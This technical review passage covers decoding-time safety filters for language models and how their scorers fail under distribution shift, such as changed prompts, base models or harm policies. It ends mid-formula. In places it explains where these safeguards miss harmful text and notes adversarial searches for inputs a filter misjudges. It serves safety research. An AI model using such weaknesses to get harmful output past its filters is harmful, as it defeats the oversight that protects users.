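# Robustness of decoding-time safety filters under distribution shift

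## What a decoding-time safety filter does and what can shift

A decoding-time safety filter scores a language model's response while the model is producing it and, depending on the score, changes the next words, rewinds the text or stops it. The filter does not change the weights of the protected model, which is called the base model. Research on such methods began around 2019 with attempts to control the tone of generated text. Developers have since built related systems of probes and classifiers for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

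Developers build a filter from prompts, responses and safety labels that they collected at one time, usually from one model and under one definition of harm. Then users send different prompts, the developer replaces the model, or the definition changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a filter and the data it receives in use, and a filter is robust to the extent that its error rates do not rise under such a shift. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report from a shared safety-classification task, describes a classifier whose score fell from 0.834 on validation data resembling its training set to 0.448 on the test set. The task concerned finished text, but the scorer inside a decoding-time filter is a similar classifier that has less text to judge.

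### Where a filter can act

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. This loop is called decoding. A decoding-time safety filter adds a scorer and a rule to the loop. The scorer gives each prefix a number meant to show how safe or harmful the response is or will be, and the rule acts on that number.

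The rule can act on the next-token probabilities, making some tokens more likely and others less likely before the software picks one. It can also act on a block of candidate text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) sample several continuations of a fixed length from the base model, keep the one with the highest score and continue from there. Or the rule can leave the writing alone and control only the release of text to the user. A steering rule changes which token comes next. A gate lets a response continue, or else stops, withholds or rewinds it.

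Safety training, by contrast, changes the base model's weights so that the model tends to produce safer text without a filter. A filter is usually added to a model that has already had this training.

A check on the finished response also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it happens later. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, describe an arrangement in which an application submits each prompt with its complete response to a safety classifier and passes or blocks the pair. The classifier is often a guard model, a separate language model trained for this task. It can assess the whole response, whereas a decoding-time scorer often has to predict the outcome from a partial one. However, the user must either wait for the whole response or read it before the verdict arrives. Mudgal and colleagues also raise the problem of delay for methods that generate several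 full responses and keep the best, which would make the wait for a long essay intolerable. Their blockwise version needs to finish only one block before it can show any text.

### Two requests through one filter

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple filter. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the base model's internal activations as input, to estimate the value of a prefix, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from there. The filter's main setting is a threshold on this value. The software draws a candidate token from the base model, the probe scores the prefix with that token attached, and the software keeps the token if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it tries another candidate, up to a fixed number. If they all fail, it uses the one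 with the highest score.

Suppose, with illustrative scores, that the threshold is 0.5 and a user asks how to get rid of ants in a kitchen. The prefix starts at 0.97. Partway through the response, the software draws the word "poison", and the score drops to 0.46 because that word appeared mostly in unsafe responses in the training data. The filter discards "poison" and accepts the next candidate, "bait", which gives a score of 0.91. The user gets a decent answer, slightly different from the equally harmless one the base model would have given. This is a false intervention, meaning a change to a response that would have been safe without the filter.

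Another user asks for a message that will frighten a former partner. The most likely openings comply with the request and score 0.2 or 0.3. A candidate that opens a refusal scores 0.8 and passes, and the base model will probably continue the refusal without further help from the filter. If none of the sampled candidates opens a refusal, the fallback picks the highest-scoring compliant opening, and the response continues even though it scores below the threshold. A gate with the same scorer would have stopped the response at that point.

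Two rates, recall and the false positive rate, describe the filter's behaviour over many requests. Suppose that without the filter, 900 of 1,000 responses would be safe and 100 unsafe. If the filter acts on 27 of the 900, its false positive rate is 3%. If it acts on 85 of the 100, its recall is 85% and its false negative rate is 15%. A stricter threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and choosing it well depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Recall includes every unsafe response the filter acts on, even if the response remains unsafe, which can happen with a steering rule, as the fallback shows.

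False interventions matter because most responses need no correction. When Einbinder and colleagues tested the base model without a filter on three safety datasets, 76% to 86% of its responses were harmless. The share is probably higher in ordinary traffic. Changing a safe response risks harming its helpfulness, coherence and style without making it safer.

### From sentiment control to safety filters

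Methods for steering a model during decoding predate their use as safety filters. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) described a method called PPLM, which attached a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute to a 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. At each step, PPLM computed how the model's internal activations would have to change to raise the classifier's score, adjusted them in that direction, and computed the next-token probabilities from the altered activations. Most of the demonstrations controlled topic and sentiment, but the paper also applied PPLM to detoxification by using a toxicity classifier and reversing the direction of the adjustment.

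PPLM was slow because every token needed several extra passes through the large model. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead used a small language model as the classifier. The small model computes how probable each next token would be in toxic text and in non-toxic text, and Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into a toxicity estimate for every candidate token at once. In the paper's sentiment experiments, generating a token with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds with GeDi, 3.1 seconds with PPLM and 0.06 seconds with no guidance.

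Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, changed what the classifier predicts. They trained it on prefixes to forecast whether the *finished* text would have the attribute, and multiplied that forecast into the base model's probabilities:

P(token | prefix, attribute) ∝ P(attribute | prefix + token) × P(token | prefix)

A harmless word that tends to lead to bad text therefore loses probability early. A safety filter works in roughly this way, with "safe" as the attribute.

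The same year, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one small model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and added the difference between their outputs to the base model's. GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52% of harmless prompts. With the largest pair of helper models, that fell to about 13%. The method worked about as well on a GPT-3 model, although OpenAI's interface exposed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. An automatic classifier judged toxicity, so its errors affect these figures. Mudgal and colleagues later used a general reward as the formal objective, and one of their examples is the log-likelihood that a response counts as safe.

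A frozen model with a detachable filter appealed to deployers because it avoided retraining. By 2021, most researchers lacked the resources to retrain a large model, whereas Liu and colleagues substantially reduced toxicity with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor. Customers who reach a model only through an interface cannot retrain it at all. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities, and Einbinder and colleagues note that developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes. The survey *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety policies and national rules keep changing after release, when training is hard to revise but a deployer can quickly update an external module.

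Yang and Klein claimed that a user could freely swap the base model for any other that divides text into the same tokens. Mudgal and colleagues likewise report that the benefits of their scorer carried over to a base model for which they had not trained it. This result is encouraging, but matching tokens guarantees only that the scorer can run with the new model. Its accuracy still needs to be measured for each new base model.

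### What can shift

The most familiar shift is in the prompts, as when a filter tuned on English small talk starts to receive medical questions in Portuguese. This doesn't necessarily make the filter worse. Dathathri and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on movie reviews and steered sentences beginning "The potato" with it. Krause and colleagues found out why such transfer can work. When they generated text directly from their model of positive movie reviews, human raters mistook more than half the results for movie reviews, even though the prompts came from books. When the same model served only as a guide for GPT-2, that share was 2%. The guide compares positive with negative reviews, and since both overuse words like "cinematic", the overuse cancels out.

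The effect of an irrelevant feature does not cancel out when the training data ties that feature to the label, so a steering method can look good on average while it fails one group of users. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM, GeDi and other methods on harmless tweets. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. In the training data, comments that mentioned these identities or used African-American English were labeled "toxic" too often, so the steering pushed text away from both. Stronger steering widened the gap. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also reports over-filtering of text about marginalized groups.

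The base model's way of answering can change while the prompts stay the same. A new release might open with a paragraph of background where the old one refused in a sentence. The scorer then has to score unfamiliar text. The correct score can also change, because it predicts how one particular model will continue. If the old model would follow that background paragraph with a refusal nine times in ten and the new one would do so four times in ten, the same prefix should now get a different score.

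Steering can itself cause distribution shift. After a filter has rejected the likeliest word five times in a row, the resulting sentence is one the base model would rarely write, so it differs from the base-model text on which the scorer was trained. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that scorers trained only on the base model's text misjudge prefixes outside its usual range, and they retrain the scorer on text produced under its own guidance. Their result probably extends to safety filters, though their experiments concern summaries, dialogue and instruction following. A gate that only stops responses mostly avoids the problem, because it scores only prefixes that the base model generated without steering.

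The share of harmful traffic can also shift, and might jump from one request in a thousand to one in ten over a weekend. The filter in the worked example has a 3% false positive rate and 85% recall. About 76% of its interventions fall on unsafe responses when one response in ten would be unsafe without the filter, but fewer than 3% do when one in a thousand would be. The scorer is equally good in both cases, but a threshold that suits one would be a poor choice for the other. In practice, the share seldom changes on its own. When Sandoval and Topcu simulated this kind of change, they raised the share of injected traffic from zero to 30%, using items from a category of harm absent from their correction layer's initial training.

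The policy that defines harm can also change. A deployer may decide, for instance, that agreeing to help with a harmful request is a violation even if nothing harmful follows. Sandoval and Topcu tested this clause. On one dataset, two classifiers that had not trained on the clause had recall about twelve points lower on it than on the clauses they had trained on, while a third that had trained on it caught 91% of violations. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) similarly found that models that often detect risky content in images do not consistently revise their verdict when a different policy applies to the same image. Monitoring the incoming text for changes cannot detect this kind of shift, because the text has not changed.

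The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Wider coverage, meaning training data that better represent the inputs the filter will receive, helps with new prompts and with prefixes that the filter's own steering creates. It does little when the policy changes, because some of the old labels become wrong, however many there are. When the share of harmful traffic changes, adjusting the threshold should come before collecting new data.

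Any of these shifts can happen through natural drift, which nobody intends, as when a product gains users in another country. In deliberate evasion, someone searches for inputs on which the filter errs and then sends more of them. An average error rate measured on ordinary traffic predicts errors on similar traffic reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what such a search will find. Dathathri and colleagues report two early measurements. On inputs that others had optimised to provoke GPT-2, PPLM cut toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three plain prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, the rate fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. The optimised inputs targeted the bare model, not the model with its filter, so the first result is no evidence about an adversary who adapts to the filter. Sandoval and Topcu use "attack" for any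 injected category of harm that their correction layer had not trained on, with no adversary involved.

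## How a scorer judges an unfinished response

Steering rules and gates act on the scorer's output, so most of these shifts do harm by causing scoring errors. Scoring a prefix is harder than scoring a finished response because the same harmless opening can precede a refusal or a threat.

### The value of a prefix

Mudgal and colleagues start from a reward r that depends on the finished response. The value of a prefix is the reward that the response will earn on average if the base model writes the rest:

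V(x, y≤t) = E[ r(x, y) ], where the base model continues from x and y≤t

Here x is the prompt, y is the finished response and y≤t is its first t tokens. In the filter described earlier, r is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so V is the probability that the finished response will be safe.

Take the earlier request for a message that will frighten a former partner, and suppose that a response has only two steps, a first word and then everything else. The base model opens with "Here" 60% of the time and with "I" 40% of the time. After "Here", it writes the threat in 80% of cases and a harmless letter in 20%. After "I", it refuses in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% "I" turns out to be the first word of the threat itself. With these illustrative numbers:

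V("Here") = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

V("I") = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

V(no words yet) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48

At every point in a response of any length, the value of the prefix equals the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the probability that the base model gives that token. This is the Bellman identity from reinforcement learning. Computing a prefix's value therefore takes only the values one step later and the base model's probabilities for the next token.

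In a real filter, r is usually a label from another model. Einbinder and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, to label each response. Their value is therefore the probability that Llama will label the finished response acceptable, and a scorer trained on these labels learns Llama's labeling mistakes too.

The definition also assumes that the base model writes the rest of the response alone, but a steering filter continues to act on later tokens. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values and their threshold rule, the chance of a safe ending under the filter is never lower than V. An accurate scorer can therefore slightly underestimate the chance that a filtered response will end safely.

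### Two ways to learn the value

Nobody can compute V exactly for a long response, because it averages over every possible continuation. Mudgal and colleagues train a scorer, V̂, to approximate it and compare two training methods.

The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts the method of Yang and Klein. The base model writes a response to a training prompt, the reward model scores the finished text, and training pulls the score of every prefix of that response towards this one reward:

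L(CD-FUDGE) = E[ ½ Σ_t ( V̂(x, y≤t) − r(x, y) )² ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from the base model

If ten sampled responses open with "Here" and two of them end safely, the targets for that prefix are eight zeros and two ones. The squared error is smallest when V̂("Here") is their mean, 0.2. Each target is wrong, since the true value is neither 0 nor 1, but the errors average out. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the same as it would be with the true values as targets. Their proof requires that the base model wrote the responses.

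The second method, CD-Q, gets its targets from the Bellman identity:

L(CD-Q) = E[ ½ Σ_t ( V̂(x, y≤t) − v_t )² ]

v_t = Σ_z π(z | x, y≤t) × V̂(x, y≤t, z) if the response continues after token t

v_t = r(x, y) if the response ends at token t

The variable z runs over all possible next tokens, and π is the probability that the base model gives each one. Each update moves V̂(x, y≤t) towards v_t while holding the scores inside v_t fixed. Suppose that early in training the scorer gives "Here" 0.5 and "I" 0.9. The target for the empty response is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. If training on finished responses later lowers the score for "Here" to 0.2, the target falls to 0.48. Over many updates, information about how responses end reaches the scores for earlier and earlier points in the text.

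CD-Q can learn from another writer's responses, as long as the developer can still get the base model's next-token probabilities. It also seems less noisy than CD-FUDGE. Mudgal and colleagues found a large difference in noise when they compared the two scorers' predictions of response length, where the correct answer is easy to check. Choosing among six candidates per block with CD-Q lengthened responses about as much as generating 50 full responses and keeping the longest. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, both scorers helped substantially in choosing between blocks of text but only a little in choosing single tokens.

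### Where the training data run out

Both losses average over training prompts and responses to them, so they weight each prefix by its frequency. Suppose that one training prompt in 10,000 concerns a particular drug, and that the base model begins one in a hundred of its answers to such prompts with a particular sentence. That prefix appears once in a million responses, so a training set of 100,000 responses has about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. Even with unlimited data, scoring this prefix 1 when the right value was 0 would add only half a millionth to the CD-FUDGE loss. In practice, the prefix's score depends on which other prefixes the network treats as similar.

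The gap is widest for next tokens that never followed the prefix in the training responses. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) examine this in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They study RAD, a steering method that, like CD-FUDGE, uses regression to predict a text's final label from each of its prefixes. They describe a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each possible next token. Most long prefixes occur only once in the training data, so most of their rows have a single known entry, and the trained network has to predict the others.

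A very crude scorer that gives each word one fixed score, whatever the context, can fit the known entries perfectly. This happens if each prefix occurs once and each word appears only in good texts or only in bad ones. Such a scorer could reject "poison" in advice about pests, as in the earlier ant example.

Real scorers are not as crude as that, but they are simpler than their design allows. Troshin and colleagues measured the rank of the tables that RAD's scorers produce, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to rebuild a table. The rank tended to be below the network's width and far below the vocabulary size. A scorer that needs less computation and can express only such low-rank tables did about as well as the original at detoxification and sentiment control. Those two tasks probably depend more on single words than a detailed safety policy does. Troshin and colleagues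 also construct a rule that blocks certain pairings of first and last names, which no low-rank table can reproduce.

CD-Q's target uses the scores of all next tokens, but training corrects a prefix's score only if some training response passes through that prefix. Suppose the training responses came from a more cautious model that never opens with "Here", and the scorer happens to give "Here" 0.9. That uncorrected score carries over to the target for the empty response, which becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9 instead of the correct 0.48.

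Scores are also less reliable near the start of a response, even when the training data match the task. *PRM-BAS* (2025) trains a process reward model on questions about images. This type of scorer rates each step of a solution by the chance that the final answer will be correct. Its training targets varied most in the first 30-token blocks, and its training loss was also highest there. This is a problem for safety filters because the opening words often determine whether the model refuses.

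### Reward models trained only on finished responses

A developer can avoid training on prefixes by applying an existing reward model for finished responses to unfinished ones. ARGS, a steering method from 2024, does this. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how this approach can go wrong in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

Such reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

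L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The formula includes only finished responses, so a reward model that minimises the loss may assign any score to an unfinished one (Theorem 1 of the paper).

The table below gives made-up scores from three reward models for one pair of three-token responses.

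| Reward model | Preferred response, after tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Rejected response, after tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, −1 |
| B | 1, 1.5, 2 | −0.5, −0.8, −1 |
| C | −3, −2, 2 | 3, 2, −1 |

All three scorers give the finished responses 2 and −1, so they have the same loss, −log σ(3), or about 0.05. A filter that used A would not change the base model's choices until the last token, the case Rashid and colleagues single out. A filter that used B would favour the preferred response from the start. A filter that used C would push the base model towards the rejected response for two tokens and then give the result a low score.

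The theorem concerns what the loss permits. A trained network is unlikely to behave like C because it applies the same weights to short and long texts, so some of what it learned about endings carries over to beginnings. In the tests by Rashid and colleagues, ARGS raised the average reward of summaries written by a version of GPT-2 from −0.11 to 1.57. On English-to-German translation, it lowered the quality score from 31.7 to 29.4, though each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points. A filter built this way may work, but its training loss is not evidence that it does.

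The remedy in the paper is to train on prefixes explicitly. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a pair after token i, let each piece inherit the label of the full response, and minimise the same kind of loss:

L_i = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w≤i) − r(x, y_l≤i) ) ]

Models A and C no longer minimise the loss. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, applying σ to the difference between two prefixes' scores now gives the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second, among the responses in the preference data. A pair whose responses both begin with the same word gives no information about that word's score, so the scorer has to learn it from pairs whose responses begin with different words.

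On summaries, the new scorer raised the average reward to 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for controlled decoding with CD-FUDGE. Fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning raised it to 2.41. On dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which are closer to a safety task, the average reward was −0.88 with the new scorer and −0.97 with ARGS. The standard errors were almost 0.2, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

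Training on prefixes gives their scores a meaning, but that meaning depends on the people or models that wrote the preference data. If those writers usually followed a certain opening with a refusal but the base model usually follows it with compliance, the score will be too high however much data the developer collects. Rare prefixes also remain rare in the training data. Theorem 3 of the paper shows that sampling with this scorer to steer a response does not reproduce any single fine-tuned model, because each token's probability is proportional to a ratio between two such models, one optimised for responses of length i and the other for length i−1. Matching one model exactly would require a sum over exponentially many continuations. The limitation in Theorem 3 shouldn't affect a gate, because a gate does not choose tokens.

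### When another model continues the prefix

CD-FUDGE and CD-Q avoid the first of these problems by predicting what the base model itself will write. But what they have to predict changes when the developer replaces that model.

In the two-step example, the new model might follow "Here" with a harmless letter in 70% of cases and "I" with a refusal in only 40%. The correct values would then be 0.7 for "Here" and 0.4 for "I", instead of 0.2 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, a scorer that was perfect for the old model would wrongly reject "Here", which now usually leads to a harmless letter, and pass "I", which now leads to a threat more often than not. A check for unusual text would not detect the problem, because the old model's responses also began with these words.

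A milder change might move every score but keep their order, for example by raising 0.2 and 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.95. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that picking the best of several candidates needs only the correct order. A rule that picks the highest score would therefore still choose the same candidate. A gate that compares the score with a fixed threshold could make new errors, because it depends on the score's exact value.

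Rashid and colleagues write that a controlled-decoding scorer needs retraining with new samples for every new base model, but Mudgal and colleagues had already tried reusing scorers without retraining. They trained scorers with CD-Q for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, then used one for response length to guide PaLM 2-S and one for helpfulness and harmlessness to guide PaLM 2-XS, both from the same family. For the second task, a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each guided response with an unguided one and picked the better. They plotted the results against how far guidance had moved the output from the base model's usual text. In both tasks, the transferred scorer did about as well as best-of-K, which generates K full responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

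The paper presents these transfer results as curves, without a table of error rates. It gives more precise figures for a related test of the scorer on a version of PaLM 2-XXS fine-tuned on preferences. With 8 candidates per block, the scorer and fine-tuned model together matched the scorer's results with 32 candidates per block on the original model. Since fine-tuning had already improved the model, this mainly shows that the scorer improved it further.

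The transfer experiment is weaker evidence about safety filters than it first appears. The first task scored response length, which has little to do with harm, and a text that is already long stays long whichever model continues it. The second task mixed harmlessness with helpfulness, so a response could win by being more helpful without being safer. All the models belonged to one family. Both of the paper's steering rules compare candidates at the same point in a response, so adding 0.3 to every candidate's score would not affect the result. The experiment therefore tested whether the scorer still ranked candidates usefully, but did not measure recall or false positives at a fixed threshold.

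The scorer was not very accurate to begin with. On pairs of finished responses from the helpfulness and harmlessness test set, CD-Q agreed with the human preference 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model it learned from and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues describe good performance on this check as necessary but not sufficient for reliable use, and they close by urging extreme caution in applying alignment methods to safety. Their result is a fair reason to try an old scorer on a new model before retraining it.

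### Transfer tests from 2025 and 2026

Most later tests of transfer concern mathematics and visual reasoning, where a program can check the final answer. They are relevant to safety filters because a process reward model estimates the same kind of quantity, with "correct" in place of "safe". *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a shift to questions harder than those in training from a shift to steps written by a different model for the same question. The second shift corresponds to a change of base model.

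PRM-BAS offers the cleanest comparison. Its scorer was trained on solutions from two models in Alibaba's Qwen series. It then guided four models whose solutions were not in the training data, two from the Qwen series and two from the InternVL series. The figures below are average scores on four benchmarks.

| Guided model | Series | Without the scorer | With the scorer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
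| Qwen2VL-2B | same as in training | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-2B | different | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | same as in training | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | different | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |

The models form two pairs with nearly equal starting scores. In each pair, the model from the unfamiliar series gained a little under four points less than the other, or roughly half to two-thirds as much. *PRM-BAS* attributes the loss to InternVL's different style of output, which was absent from the scorer's training data. In a second experiment, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 62.3 with a scorer trained only on that model's solutions, 61.1 with one trained only on solutions by its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 62.4 with one trained on both. The mismatch between neighbouring versions of one model therefore lowered the score by about a point, and the broader training set did not lower it.

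Other scorers transferred much worse. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, used several public process reward models to guide Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through competition mathematics. Some scorers helped both models more as the number of candidates grew. With others, step-by-step search did worse than majority voting, which samples many answers and takes the most common one without a scorer. Liu and colleagues argue that a mismatched scorer does more damage when it selects every step, because an early error confines the search to poor continuations. In one case study, a weak scorer gave high marks to short, wrong responses. It was trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens, while a related scorer trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens led the search to correct answers. The weak scorer seems to have learned to favor short responses because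 the model that wrote its training data tended to produce them. The scorers also differ in size and label quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the base model.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven results. Guided search with its scorer beat majority voting by 6.9 points for a one-billion-parameter Llama model and by 4.4 points for a slightly larger Qwen model, but performance degraded with larger models. This may be partly because strong models need less guidance, as Liu, Gao and colleagues suggest for their own results.

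These studies mostly measure whether guidance improves answers, which depends on the order of the scores. Park and colleagues tested the accuracy of the scores themselves by having each model finish the same partial solution many times and comparing its success rate with the scorer's prediction. Even leading process reward models overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker models and harder problems. They find this unsurprising because the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and the scorer has no input that identifies that model. In a safety filter, the equivalent error would be to overestimate the chance of a safe ending for the least safe base model.

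A scorer may become less reliable as the base model changes without any sign of this in its scores. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes training a model to raise its scores from a fixed process reward model, which had learned from 10,000 sampled attempts. The base model changed gradually while the scorer stayed the same. Scores on validation data kept rising, while the model's real success rate peaked and then fell. Training several scorers on different parts of the data did not expose the problem, because all their scores rose together. Ordinary model updates should cause less trouble because they do not optimise against the filter's scorer, but a developer still can't verify that a scorer works on a new base model by checking its average score.

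There is less direct evidence from safety. *HumblePRM* (2026) used scorers built on a small Qwen model to train Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with a different tokenizer. Gemma's score on ambiguous safety-related images rose from 58.97% to 63.59%, whereas training with a scorer that rated only final outcomes lowered it to 55.42%. This is encouraging evidence that scorers can transfer across model families, although here they were used to train Gemma rather than to filter its output.

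*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to forecast harm from a prefix, using labels made by letting other models finish it. One version was trained on continuations by Llama 3 8B and another on continuations by Qwen2.5 7B, with the rest of the setup kept the same. On 813 unsafe responses, the Llama version missed 4.6% and the Qwen version missed 7.8%, about two-thirds more. The Llama version also acted by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe in 93.8% of cases, against 85.9% for the Qwen version. But it was somewhat stricter, with a false positive rate of 5.2% against 4.4% on harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, so a different threshold might close part of the gap. A version trained on continuations by a mixture of four models missed 4.9% and had a false positive rate of 4.5%. The paper's claim of transfer between model families is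 about reusing these labels to train other guard models. The paper does not compare the guard's accuracy across different protected models.

### Scorers that read text and probes that read activations

A scorer that reads text can run beside any base model, even one that the developer reaches only through an interface. A probe cannot, because it depends on the internal representations of a particular model version. Einbinder and colleagues trained a separate probe, a small three-layer network, for each of their three base models. Kavumba and colleagues count this dependence as a weakness of probes in general.

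If the new model produces a different number of activations, the old probe fails to run, and the developer finds out at once. An update that keeps the same architecture is more dangerous. The probe still runs, but fine-tuning may have changed what the activations represent, so the scores can be wrong without any error message. A text scorer has this risk whenever the model changes, because it never fails to run.

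Probes do have an advantage in forecasting, because the value of a prefix depends on what a particular model will do next, and that model's activations may contain information about this that the text lacks. Two models can write the same first sentence, after which one refuses and the other complies. A text scorer must give both prefixes the same score, but a probe trained on the model generating the response could tell them apart. None of these studies compares the two kinds of scorer on the same base models before and after an update, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

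Text scorers also need a separate network. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates for every token added 47% to the base model's computation with Llama-2-7B and 430% with the much smaller GPT-2 large. A probe is much smaller than a text scorer, but a filter that uses one to test several candidate tokens must still run the base model on each candidate to get its activations.

Reusing a text scorer with a new base model saves less work than it seems to, because the scorer may need correcting for that model. Park and colleagues correct an overoptimistic scorer by sampling partial solutions, having the given model finish each one repeatedly, and retraining only the scorer's final layer on the observed success rates. Correcting a safety filter this way would require collecting and labelling responses from the new base model, which is also most of the work of training a new probe.

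## How scoring errors pass through steering rules

The harm a wrong score does depends on the steering rule that acts on it. Some rules let a small part of every error through to the text, while others block small errors completely and pass large ones on in full. The formulas below use z for a candidate next token, π(z) for the probability the base model gives it, and V(z) for the value of the prefix with z attached. A real filter has only an estimate of that value, V̂(z).

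### Four ways to use a score

The exponential tilt multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its value:

q(z) ∝ π(z) × exp(λ V(z))

Here q is the new probability and λ sets the strength of the steering, with λ = 0 leaving the base model unchanged. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, at each step, this rule gives the best balance between a higher average value and a small departure from the base model, where λ is the weight on value relative to departure. Only differences between scores matter. If one token scores 0.1 higher than another, the rule multiplies its odds against the other by exp(0.1λ), whether the scores are 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.8 and 0.9.

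ARGS, the method that applies a reward model for finished text to unfinished responses, adds the score to the probability:

s(z) = π(z) + w × V(z)

It computes this sum for the K most probable tokens and always picks the token with the highest sum. A scoring error therefore either changes the chosen token or has no effect.

Blockwise best-of-K samples K continuations b₁, …, b_K of M tokens each and keeps one:

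chosen block = the b with the largest V(b)

The base model's probabilities affect which blocks the software samples, but not which of them it keeps.

Value-filtered decoding is the filter from the earlier examples about ants and a former partner. It uses a threshold c:

q(z) = π(z) / Z if V(z) ≥ c, and q(z) = 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. Einbinder and colleagues prove that this distribution is the closest to the base model's among those that give no probability to tokens below the threshold. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so if the filter rejects nothing, the response is exactly what the base model would have written. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the filter left 83% of responses unchanged at its most lenient setting and 13% at its strictest. The three methods it was compared with, including ARGS and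 a version of the tilt, changed every response.

Computing Z would require scoring every token in the vocabulary, so the filter uses the sampling loop described earlier, which draws up to 40 candidates for each token. The first candidate that passes follows the formula exactly, even though the filter never computes Z. If all 40 fail, the fallback picks a token that the formula would have ruled out.

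In most of the tests by Einbinder and colleagues, fewer than 10% of responses used the fallback, but about 70% did at the strictest setting on the Anthropic prompts. Raising the number of candidates from 10 to 80 did not lower that figure. At some point in most of these responses, almost no likely token reached the threshold, so the fallback was not due to unlucky draws. With 40 candidates, the judge still rated 96% of the responses harmless, the same as at the next-strictest setting, where the fallback was much rarer. The extra strictness made the responses less like the base model's without making them measurably safer.

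### One wrong score

Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and true values of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. The base model alone would reach a safe ending 54.5% of the time. The table compares a tilt with λ = 2 and a filter with c = 0.5 when the scorer scores B and C correctly but may overrate A. The safety figures assume the base model writes everything after this token.

| Score given to A | Tilt: chance of A | Tilt: safe endings | Filter: chance of A | Filter: safe endings |
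|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (correct) | 30.6% | 72.6% | 0% | 91.3% |
| 0.45 | 37.3% | 68.5% | 0% | 91.3% |
| 0.60 | 44.5% | 64.0% | 60% | 54.5% |

The tilt gets gradually worse as the error grows. The filter is unaffected until A's score reaches 0.5. At that point all three tokens pass, so the base model's probabilities return and the filter loses all its benefit. ARGS with w = 1 also changes abruptly, always picking B when A scores below 0.60 and A when it scores above.

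Einbinder and colleagues give worst-case bounds that generalise both patterns. They assume that no score is wrong by more than η and ask how far the next-token probabilities can move from what the same rule would produce with correct scores. Their measure is total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens. For the filter (Proposition 3.6), the worst case is

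max( M₊ / Z, M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋) )

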